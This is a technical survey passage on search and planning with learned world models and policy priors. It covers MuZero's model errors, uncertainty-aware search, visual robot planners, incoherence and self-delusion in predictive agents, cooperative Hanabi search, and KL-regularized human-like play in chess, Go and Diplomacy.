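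MuZero trains its policy prior on its own searches, as AlphaZero does. Its world model converts the current state into a list of numbers, updates the list for each imagined action, and uses the result to predict the reward, the value and the search's action probabilities. It does not predict what the next screen or board will look like. Its predictions need to be accurate only for choosing actions.

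He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the agent's learned models are accurate enough for planning. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured each model's value prediction error, which is the absolute difference between the total reward the model predicts for a given state and sequence of actions and the total the real environment would give.

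The error for the agent's usual behavior, which includes its search, was close to zero over short sequences. It grew steadily with sequence length, although no sequence was longer than those used in training.

He and colleagues then evaluated all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and every possible sequence of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences from each state by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's behavior became less varied and left more sequences untried.

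These are absolute errors, so they do not show that the model overrates unlikely actions on average. But a wide spread of errors is enough to mislead a planner, because choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates.

Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible agent would carry out, so He and colleagues also tested the models on behavior that a planner would benefit from finding. They saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the agent's behavior at another. Each model was most accurate for the behavior of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better behavior the same agents learned later. A deeper search will not find a good plan if the model does not assign that plan a high value. The effect was less clear in Breakout, where the test covered only five actions.

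### Whether the prior keeps the search on safe ground

If the model is least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes, a search that follows the policy prior should encounter fewer errors. He et al. tested this by comparing MuZero's normal search with a "free search" that gave every action the same prior. They ran both searches in the learned model and in an exact copy of the environment. To isolate the world model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play in the same model the search used.

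| Environment | Free search in the learned model | Search with the policy prior in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than in the exact model | Better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

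With exact rules, a policy prior mainly saves time, so a search not guided by the prior should catch up as it runs more simulations. In the exact model, the gap between the two searches did shrink this way. In the learned model, the gap was larger, except in Breakout, and did not shrink nearly as quickly. A prior that only made the search faster would not produce this difference.

The most direct evidence comes from Cart Pole. After 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues measured the model's errors along the paths each search simulated. The search with the policy prior stayed closer to that prior, as measured by KL divergence, and its paths had smaller errors than those of the free search. This supports the claim that the prior keeps the search where the model is reliable. The researchers report this measurement for only one simple environment early in training, and they infer the same explanation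 for the other two environments from the planning results. They also caution that their conclusions may not apply to world models trained in other ways.

In AlphaZero, a low prior reflects only what earlier searches chose. In MuZero, it also suggests that the agent has seldom taken the action in similar states, and therefore that the model was trained on few real examples of its outcome. A high value estimate in MuZero is thus more likely to be wrong for a low-prior action than for a familiar one, so the policy prior can serve as a rough substitute for the missing e in Smith and Winkler's correction.

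The prior is only a rough guide to the model's errors. A rare action can be easy to predict, perhaps because it resembles a common one, and the model also makes errors about common actions when it looks far ahead. The prior should also offer less protection in longer searches, since its influence under the PUCT rule declines as simulations accumulate. He et al. nevertheless report that additional simulations with the prior in place tended to help.

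This protection also limits the search, because a search that stays near the agent's usual behavior cannot find much that is better. The policy improvement theorem does not guarantee improvement when the values are wrong. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero succeeds more because its model gives the program a richer way to represent values and policies than because its planning finds new behavior.

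Some versions of MuZero exclude most unlikely actions before the search begins. Hubert and colleagues developed Sampled MuZero for tasks with too many possible actions to list, such as controlling a robot's joints. It searches only a small sample of actions. If it draws 20 from the prior, an action with a probability of one in ten thousand has about a 0.2% chance of being included. The search weights each sampled action by its share of the sample, multiplied by its prior and divided by the probability of drawing it. When the sample is drawn from the prior itself, the last two cancel, so an action drawn once among the 20 starts with a weight of one in twenty, however unlikely it was. Sampling therefore excludes most unlikely actions, but gives no extra protection against model errors about those it includes.

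### Searching with an estimate of uncertainty

A more direct remedy is to estimate how uncertain the model is about each action and include that estimate in the search, as Oren and colleagues do in Epistemic MCTS. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more experience can reduce it. One way to estimate it is to measure how new a state and action are compared with those the agent has already tried.

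After each simulation, Epistemic MCTS carries a variance back up the tree along with the usual value estimate. If a simulation passes through several predicted rewards and ends with a value estimate, the variance of the total is

Σ γ^(2j) · Var(reward j) + γ^(2T) · Var(final value),

where γ is the discount for each step of delay, j numbers the steps from 0, and T is the number of steps before the final estimate. The formula treats the errors as independent. An action that leads to poorly known states several moves later therefore receives a high uncertainty even if its immediate result is well known. The search then replaces Q(a) in the PUCT rule with

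Q(a) + β · σ(a),

where σ(a) is the average of the standard deviations carried back through the action.

The sign of β determines whether the agent seeks or avoids uncertainty. Suppose a familiar action has a value estimate of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.6 and a σ of 0.4. With β at 1, the scores are 0.6 and 1.0, so the agent tries the unfamiliar action. With β at −1, they are 0.4 and 0.2, so it chooses the familiar one. An agent that is still learning may benefit from trying the unfamiliar action, because doing so produces data the model lacks. The familiar action is safer for an agent in use, where a mistake has serious consequences.

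Oren and colleagues use a positive β, so their results concern exploration, not caution. They tested Epistemic MCTS on Deep Sea, a benchmark in which the agent finds the reward only after a long series of correct actions. Ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve it, but Epistemic MCTS solved it, and much faster than a version that used uncertainty without carrying it through the search. In a second test, the agent had to write programs in Subleq, a programming language with a single instruction. Epistemic MCTS found correct programs for a harder task with far fewer samples than AlphaZero. The agent knew the exact rules of Subleq, so the uncertainty in that test was in its value estimates, not in a world model.

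The ordinary policy prior can work against this kind of exploration because it steers the search away from actions the agent has rarely taken. Oren and colleagues therefore say the agent needs a separate prior trained for exploration. Such an agent will often choose actions that its ordinary prior rates as unlikely, because its designers want the information those actions provide.

Zhang, Chandra and da Silva (2026) take the cautious approach in *What Should World Models Plan Over?* with MotionPort, a planner for simulated robots. They point out that a world model learns from recorded movements, whereas the planner evaluates commands selected for their low predicted cost. MotionPort uses two separately trained world models and penalizes any plan for which their predictions differ. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, it reached the goal in 92.7% of attempts, compared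 with 47.3% for the best of six other planners. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to this improvement, because MotionPort also changed how the planner represents movements, where its search starts and how it measures progress. A disagreement penalty can also miss errors, because two models that learned from the same data may make the same mistake.

### Predicted and real outcomes in visual planners

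Planners with large visual world models usually work toward a picture of the goal. The model predicts how the scene will look after a series of actions, and the planner chooses the series whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists exploiting overestimated actions as a known weakness of planners that search by sampling.

A model can make realistic predictions and still lead a planner to choose badly. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) measures a planner by its regret, the difference between the expected value of the best available action and that of the action chosen. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5. If the model overrates both by 0.3, the planner still picks the better one and has no regret. A model with smaller errors can lead to a worse decision. If it rates the first action correctly but overrates the second by 0.15,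 the planner picks the second and has a regret of 0.1.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined individual failures to see whether the search or the model caused them. Their planners use the cross-entropy method, which has no learned policy prior. It draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 10 with the lowest predicted cost, draws another 300 near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The predicted cost is mainly the distance between the predicted final scene and the goal picture.

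For each failed task, the researchers calculated the planner's own cost for a sequence of actions known to work. If that cost was lower than the cost of every recorded candidate, the planner would have chosen the working sequence if it had found it, and they call this a search failure. Otherwise, the model had ranked an unsuccessful candidate at least as high as a known solution, which is a scoring failure.

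On PushT, search failures accounted for 29 of 34 failures with the model DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with the model JEPA-WM. Adding action sequences from recorded demonstrations to the final candidates raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 78 out of 96 with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. Both models could therefore rank a good plan above the other candidates when the search had missed it.

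On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but the door stopped halfway. Jia and colleagues then calculated the cost of each plan twice, from the real final scene and from the predicted one. They scored how well the cost separated successes from failures, where 1 means every success had a lower cost than every failure and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.94 for the real scenes, so the cost was a sound measure of success, but it lost almost all of its usefulness on the predicted scenes, where the score was 0.54.

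This is the optimizer's curse in a planner that evaluates 9,000 sequences for each decision. If all the sequences were equally good and had independent errors, the one with the best score would look about 3.8 standard deviations better than it was. Real candidates are not independent, because each round samples near the previous winners, but the experiments match the general prediction. Quadrupling the search reduced the real cost only where failures came from the search, and the reduction was clear only for DINO-WM. Where failures came from scoring, the larger search mostly reduced the predicted cost.

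For Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found a better method that did not use the model. They took the 30 recorded demonstrations that best matched the robot's current and intended positions, averaged their actions, and carried out the result. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Planners that used the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. Restricting the model to plausible actions was not enough, because its ranking of them was still unreliable.

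The type of failure also depends on how good the model is. Storing the PushT models' numbers with less precision turned their search failures into scoring failures, although the task and search stayed the same. Placing the goal twice as far away also turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures. A larger search budget can therefore help a planner on short tasks but help little on longer ones.

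A plan and its result can also differ when a robot's controller does not follow the planned path exactly. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) addresses this planning–execution gap by adjusting the world model's predictions to match a particular controller's observed behavior, without changing the model itself. Without such an adjustment, the planner may choose a plan that the robot cannot carry out, even if the model correctly predicts the result of the planned path.

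Planners can correct some errors by observing what happened and planning again. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners that observe the real outcome after every step with planners that see only the first observation and then rely on their own predictions.

| Steps predicted ahead | Success without new observations | Success with replanning after every step |
|---|---|---|
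| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 52% |

Looking further ahead helped in both cases, so the benefit of foresight can outweigh the harm from accumulated errors. New observations helped more when the plan was long enough to reach the goal. They give each new plan a correct starting point, but the planner still uses the model to rank its next actions. Even with new observations and a long enough plan, it failed in nearly half of the episodes.

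## Experiments on agents that misjudge later actions, their own or a partner's

Even a planner that predicts its environment perfectly can misjudge a plan, because the plan's value also depends on what the agent and any partner do later. In this section, "the model" means a forecast of these later actions.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, studied agents built directly from such forecasts. They trained a network to predict recorded games, each labelled with its result. They then set the label to a win, and the agent took the actions the network predicted, without any search. It therefore picked actions that are common in winning games, which are not always the best ones.

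### The three-cards game

In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose the recorded games come from 800 players who choose at random. Of the 400 who open with a diamond, 100 play two more and win. Of the 400 who open with a heart, 200 win. Since 100 of the 300 wins begin with a diamond, a model that has learned these games perfectly gives the diamond a probability of 1/3 when the label is a win.

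Yet this agent would win every time it opened with a diamond. The only winning continuation is two more diamonds, and with the label set to a win, the model gives each of them a probability of 1. The agent opens as if a less competent player would make the later choices, because the opening probability reflects how random players would continue. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch between the assumed later play and the agent's own predictor-policy incoherence.

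Such caution is right for some players. If a player chooses a diamond with probability q in each later round, opening with a diamond wins with probability q², which beats opening with the heart only if q is above about 0.71. The heart is therefore the better opening for the random players, whose q is 0.5, but the diamond is better for the agent, whose q is 1.

Retraining the model on the agent's own successful games corrects the error. The agent opens with a diamond in a third of its games and wins all of them, while it opens with a heart in the rest and wins half. Half of its wins therefore begin with a diamond, so the retrained model gives a diamond opening a probability of 1/2. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond opening wins twice as often as a heart opening.

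| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Expected reward | Incoherence at the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.057 |
| Model with the label set to a win | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.059 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.057 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.044 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.028 |

The last column gives the KL divergence between the player's openings in the games it wins and its openings in all its games. Douglas and colleagues define a policy's incoherence as the sum of this divergence over all positions. Setting the label to a win makes the opening worse but improves play in the later rounds by more, so the expected reward rises from 3/8 to 2/3.

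A planner with search can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent looks one move ahead at every turn and evaluates each move by simulating the rest of the game with random players. At the opening, it values the diamond at 1/4 and the heart at 1/2, so it plays the heart. If it had opened with the diamond, the same search would have found the right card in both later rounds, and it would have been certain to win. Its expected reward is instead 1/2, which is still better than the 3/8 of random play, as the policy improvement theorem requires.

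AlphaGo's first value network also evaluated positions as if later play would be weaker than it actually was. Searching further ahead reduces this error, because the agent works out more of its later moves instead of relying on a forecast of them. Training on the search's results also reduces it, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero's method can be seen as doing this.

### How far retraining can correct the forecast

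Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy and reduces incoherence to zero in the limit. Each round changes the policy as follows:

new probability of a in s = old probability × P(win | s, a) / P(win | s),

where the chances of winning assume that the agent continues with its old policy. The theorem requires a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a fixed starting state. What follows an action may depend only on the current state and that action. The reward must be all or nothing and come at the end. The original policy must also give every action some probability in every state.

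Like the convergence proof for UCT, this proof works backward from the last decision. At that decision, an action's chance of winning never changes, so each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a better action by the same factor.

This can take a long time for an action with a low prior. Suppose an action has a prior of one in ten thousand and wins 55% of the time, while its only alternative wins 50% of the time. Each round multiplies the action's odds by 1.1, so it takes 97 rounds to become the more likely choice. The theorem also assumes that each round captures the policy's behavior exactly, as if from unlimited games. A sample of 10,000 games would have about a 58% chance of containing no win with the rare action. A model that exactly fitted the wins in such a sample would give the action a probability of zero, and later rounds could not raise it.

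Douglas and colleagues used tic-tac-toe to test retraining. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, set the label to a win and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it further on 10,000 of its own games, twice in succession, and repeated the experiment four times. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Further training | Score moving first | Score moving second | KL divergence moving first | KL divergence moving second |
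|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7125 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| One round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The KL divergence here is between the model's play with the label set to a win and its play without that label. It fell after one round and rose after the next, while the scores improved both times. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees better play but only an eventual fall in incoherence. Even in the three-cards game, where the calculation is exact, the divergence at the opening rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before it falls.

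The model's play without the label also improved. When it moved first, its score rose from 0.5725 to 0.7675, higher than the original model's score with the label set to a win. Douglas and colleagues do not compare this with a model given the same amount of extra training on the original games, so some of the improvement may have come from training for longer.

### When an agent's own action misleads it

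Recorded actions can also reflect information that the model never receives. An agent can then treat its own action as evidence of something it has not observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses these errors, known as auto-suggestive delusions.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with an expert stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, trades accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trained on records of the trades, but not on what the expert knew, learns that buying and selling are equally common and that both always lead to a profit. These predictions are correct for the expert's trades. When the model chooses the trades itself, it buys or sells at random and still predicts that it is certain to profit, although its real chance is one half.

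The expert's purchase was evidence of a coming rise because the expert bought only when a rise was coming. The agent's purchase has no such cause. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat its own actions as interventions, which provide evidence only through their results. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. An agent that treats its action as evidence updates its belief in proportion to

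P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ, a),

while an agent that treats it as an intervention leaves out P(a|θ).

They demonstrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, its probability that machine 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats its choice as evidence, that probability rises to 33%, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were best, and this outweighs the loss.

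An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can become easy to predict while playing badly. In one published run, it played the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. The agent settled on an inferior machine in two of the three runs in which it treated its actions as evidence. In all three runs in which it treated them as interventions, it had mostly moved to the best machine by the end.

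The problem disappears if the model can observe everything that influenced the expert. In Go, both players see the whole board, so AlphaGo could imitate human moves without guessing at hidden stones. Ordinary planning methods also avoid the problem, because they treat the agent's action as a choice and do not infer what caused it. Language models are more prone to the problem, since their training text reflects things its writers knew but did not write down. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is "Maxwell" and then continues as if the name were established.

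Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can say what they would have done at each point in the agent's own attempts. Recordings of the expert alone are not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the agent chose differently. Douglas and colleagues instead trained the agent on the real results of its own actions.

One experiment tested this with a padlock that has 15 two-way switches. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. In the training games, experts who knew the whole code flipped only the switches that needed changing. The model could learn the ten fixed settings, but it also learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished setting the last five. When the model set those five itself, it predicted success far too confidently.

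| Training | Delusion measure | Codes found |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | Not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock will open. Further training cut this measure to about an eighth of its earlier value, but the agent found hardly any more codes. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once will try 6 of the 32 remaining combinations, or about 19%. The agent's success rate was close to 19%, which suggests that it had learned to predict its failures without learning to go back and try other combinations.

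### Search with a partner in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five colored stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a limited hint about a partner's cards, discards a card or plays one. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that the game has no separate channel for communication, so players also have to communicate through their actions.

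Players can do this by agreeing in advance on a base policy that determines what each of them will do in any situation. Suppose player A's policy is to discard only when player B has no playable card, and B thinks there is a 30% chance of having one. When A discards, B's estimate falls to zero. But if A is searching, and the search leads A to discard in half of the cases in which B does have a playable card, the correct estimate is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. An unexpected move in Hanabi can therefore give the partner false beliefs about the cards, whereas a strong move in Go is just as strong if nobody expected it.

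*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents a search method called SPARTA to deal with this. In its simplest version, only one player searches and everyone else follows the base policy.

1. The searcher calculates the probability of every hand it might hold, using the visible cards, the hints and its partners' past actions.
2. For each available action, it draws possible hands from this distribution and simulates the rest of the game. In these simulations, all players follow the base policy after that action, including the searcher.
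3. It plays the action with the highest average score if that average is more than 0.05 points above the average for the base policy's action. Otherwise, it follows the base policy.

Facebook AI (2019), the researchers' employer, called the first step the hardest part of search in Hanabi. The probabilities are exact because the partners follow the base policy. The simulations also include the partners' reactions, so an unusual discard that would mislead a partner into a bad play gets a lower average score.

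Lerer and colleagues prove that the expected score with search is at least the expected score of the base policy minus

2TΔ|A| / √N,

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per turn. The possible loss shrinks to zero as N grows, but the bound is very loose at practical budgets. For a game of 60 turns with 20 actions, a 25-point range and 5,000 simulations per turn, it allows a loss of about 850 points.

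The experimental results are much better than the bound. The table gives average scores for two players, with the share of perfect games in brackets. SmartBot is a handwritten strategy, and DQN and SAD are learned ones.

| Base policy | No search | One player searches | Both can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
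| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

If the players search independently, each assuming that the other is following the base policy, both have false beliefs as soon as either departs from that policy. Lerer and colleagues report that scores are then poor and the guarantee no longer holds.

When both players can search, each avoids this by reproducing the other's search, including its random numbers. Since a player does not know what its partner can see, it must repeat the search for every hand that fits the public information, and a two-player game can have nearly 10 million such hands. The players therefore agree on a limit on the number of hands, and they can delay the calculation until later hints rule out enough of them. With SmartBot and a limit of 10,000 hands, they searched on 86% of turns instead of 50%. The score rose from 24.21 to 24.48, but each game required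 about a thousand times as many simulations.

Another option, which needs less computation, is to train a new base policy on the search's choices. Lerer and colleagues trained a network to imitate SmartBot with one player searching, and the network scored 23.32 without search. It kept only about a quarter of the improvement from search, but both players could then use the new policy as their convention. Adding search for one player raised the score to 24.37.

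### Moves that need an unusual reply

SPARTA also underestimates the searcher's own later play, because in its simulations the searcher follows the base policy from the next turn on, whereas in the actual game it searches again. In Lerer and colleagues' games, the average predicted score started at the base policy's score and rose throughout the game as further searches improved the play. As in the three-cards game, such an underestimate can lead an agent to reject a move that would succeed only with better play later.

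An agent can misjudge its partner's later actions in a similar way. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that SPARTA cannot find a pair of moves that works only if both players depart from the base policy. In its simulations the partner always follows the base policy, so the unusual first move looks bad. Checking every such pair of policies in Hanabi would mean comparing about 20^20 possibilities.

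Fickinger and colleagues instead retrain the policy network during the game, using simulated continuations of the current situation. In the version for both players, the search uses only public information, so each player could in principle repeat it and know the new policy. In the experiments, they ran the search once and gave the result to both players.

| Hanabi version | Base policy | SPARTA, both can search | Retraining during play, both players |
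|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 8 hint tokens | 24.23 (63.2%) | 24.61 (75.5%) | 24.62 (75.9%) |
| Harder, 2 hint tokens | 22.99 (17.5%) | 23.67 (26.9%) | 23.76 (31.0%) |

Each figure comes from 2,000 games. In the normal game, the difference between the two methods is too small to be meaningful. In the harder game, the share of perfect games is fairly good evidence that searching for joint departures helps. This search took about 180 seconds per move, compared with 4 seconds for SPARTA with one player searching.

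### Learned beliefs about hidden information

SPARTA's exact probabilities require too much computation when a game has much more hidden information. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces them with a network trained to predict the hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, use the same idea in Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible configurations.

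Ataraxos uses a belief network to draw plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, then plays out each candidate move using its own policy network for both players. It shifts its policy toward the moves with better results, with a KL penalty to limit the change. It then draws its move at random from the new policy. Strong play in Stratego requires this randomness, so even someone with a complete copy of the program could not be sure of its next move.

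The belief network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so its forecasts are for an opponent who arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would, and humans play differently. Ataraxos still won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who knew that the program would not adapt to him. An agent can evidently play very well with an imperfect forecast of the other player, although 20 games against one person are a weaker test than games against the trained adversaries that beat KataGo.

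Sokota and colleagues also applied the method to Hanabi and report a new best result for every number of players. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports that one handwritten strategy, combined with SPARTA, comes close to a perfect score, averaging 24.96 with four players and 24.94 with five. In that strategy, players use an agreed code that lets a single hint instruct all the other players at once.

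All these Hanabi scores come from teams that prepared together. Lerer and colleagues consider this reasonable for robots in one factory or self-driving cars from one company, but they leave open how well search works with an imperfect model of the partner. A human partner has not agreed to the program's base policy and may read an unusual move differently. One response is to learn the base policy from human games and penalize the search for departing from it, as *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) does with a modified version of SPARTA.

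## Experiments that keep search close to human behaviour

Hanabi programs can agree on a base policy before the game, but a program that plays with strangers has to fit in with their existing habits. It can learn a policy prior that predicts those habits from records of human play, and its designers can penalize the search for departing from that prior. AlphaGo's prior also predicted human moves, but its designers used it only as a guide to promising moves and did not mind how far the search departed from it.

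### Search and the prediction of human chess moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine chess networks, called Maia, to predict the moves of players at different levels. Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in one rating band. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900. They tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each band, skipping the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

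The best Maia network chose the human's move in 52.9% of positions. Leela Chess Zero, which learned from its own games, reached at most 46%, and Stockfish about 41%. Chess sites often make Stockfish easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it looks, but this did not make its play more human. The strongest versions of Stockfish tested predicted players' moves best at almost every skill level, including the weak ones.

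Maia plays without search. When the researchers added ten simulations of tree search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference. This suggests that planning makes a program play less like a human even when its prior and value estimates both come from human games.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues added search to three of the Maia networks and found that it improved their predictions of human moves. They relied on the fact that MCTS implicitly penalizes KL divergence from its prior, more strongly as the constant c in the PUCT rule increases. When the prior predicts human moves, c therefore controls how human-like the program's play remains.

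They tried five values of c in chess and Go, with 50 simulations per move. Their Go network had learned from about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the human's move, and how often the program with search beat the same network without it, counting a draw as half a win. The chess results in the table use the network for 1900-rated players.

| c | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: wins | Go: moves predicted | Go: wins |
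|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c to 2 improved both the predictions and the play. At lower values, the program kept getting stronger but played less like a human, and at 0.5 it predicted moves worse than the network alone. Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier failure of search to the settings of a standard chess engine. Those settings may not fully explain it, because the largest loss in their tests, 3.7 points for the network trained on 1100-rated players, is smaller than the loss the Maia team found.

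A little search probably helps because people plan too. It added 1.1 points when the program predicted the moves of 1900-rated players, but only 0.2 points for 1100-rated players. The gain was also larger in slower games. For 1900-rated players, it was 0.8 points when each side had three minutes for the whole game and 2.2 points when each had fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move.

Search also addresses a weakness of pure imitation, which copies strong players' moves without the calculation behind them. The strongest Maia network plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates. Search makes the network much stronger and improves its predictions, so a suitable c should bring the program closer to those people in both strength and choice of moves. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program in games against humans.

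These programs lost the chance of finding a move like AlphaGo's move 37. With only 50 simulations, the search would normally never visit a move with a human probability of one in ten thousand, however good it was. The search improved play by choosing better among moves that people often make.

### Matching a player's strength

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that searches longer where a person would think longer. Its network learned from 91 million fast games on Lichess. For each position, it predicts the human's move, how many seconds the human will take and the result of the game. The number of search simulations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50 per move.

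Several versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The program aims to match its opponent's level so that each side wins about half the time. The version with the variable budget missed this target by an average of 49 Elo points across opponents rated from 1000 to 2600. It came closer than the version without search and a version that always used 50 simulations. Against opponents rated around 2500, it played at about their level, although it had learned only from human games.

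Allie's network predicted 55.7% of human moves without search, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same test. It was a different type of network and, unlike the Maia networks in that comparison, took the whole game so far as input. Improving the network thus raised accuracy by more than adding search had in the earlier experiments, although the two studies used different test games. Programs that only predict moves still have little need for search, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still uses Maia without search as its baseline.

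### Diplomacy, where others must anticipate the agent

In the board game Diplomacy, as in Hanabi, an agent can do worse when other players find it hard to understand. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of its 34 supply centers wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support is wasted if the attack goes somewhere else. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal that depends on trust and coordination. "No press" means that players cannot talk, so they must infer one another's plans from the orders.

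Paquette and colleagues trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. According to Jacob and colleagues, cooperation broke down as a result of the self-play. Another program, DORA, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the full game with agents other than itself. It predicted only 29.1% of human orders in Jacob and colleagues' tests.

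Jacob and colleagues' own Diplomacy program uses an explicit penalty. Each player's policy π maximizes

(expected score of π) − λ · KL(π, human forecast).

If the other players' policies are fixed and an action a has an average score of u(a), the best policy is

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) / Z,

where τ(a) is the action's probability in the human forecast and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same form for language models and interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the original distribution as the prior and the reward as evidence.

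The constant λ sets how much better a rare action must be before the agent prefers it. Suppose people choose one action 9,999 times in 10,000 and another only once. The formula makes them equally likely when the rare action's score is higher by λ × ln(9,999), or about 9.2λ. If scores range from 0 to 1, the rare action must be better by about 0.92 when λ is 0.1, but by only 0.009 when λ is 0.001. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, Jacob and colleagues prove a related limit on how much the penalty can weaken play. Once the computation has converged, neither player could gain more than λ × ln(1/p) by switching to another policy, where p is the probability that a human would choose that player's rarest action.

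On each turn, the program chooses its orders in four steps.

1. It draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players from the human-imitating network.
2. It simulates the turn repeatedly. Each time, it draws one set of orders per player, then uses a value network trained on human games to score each player's alternatives against the other players' orders.
3. After each simulation, it shifts every player's policy toward the orders with the best average score, while the penalty pulls the policy back toward the human forecast.
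4. After 512 simulations, it draws its own orders from its average policy over all of them.

The program therefore models the other players as departing from human habits only when doing so would benefit them, and it chooses its own actions by the same rule. Step 1 also excludes most rare actions before the penalty applies.

With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much when it played against six copies of the imitating network. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the searches without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. The higher score in Diplomacy differs from the results in chess and Go, where a weaker penalty had always meant stronger play.

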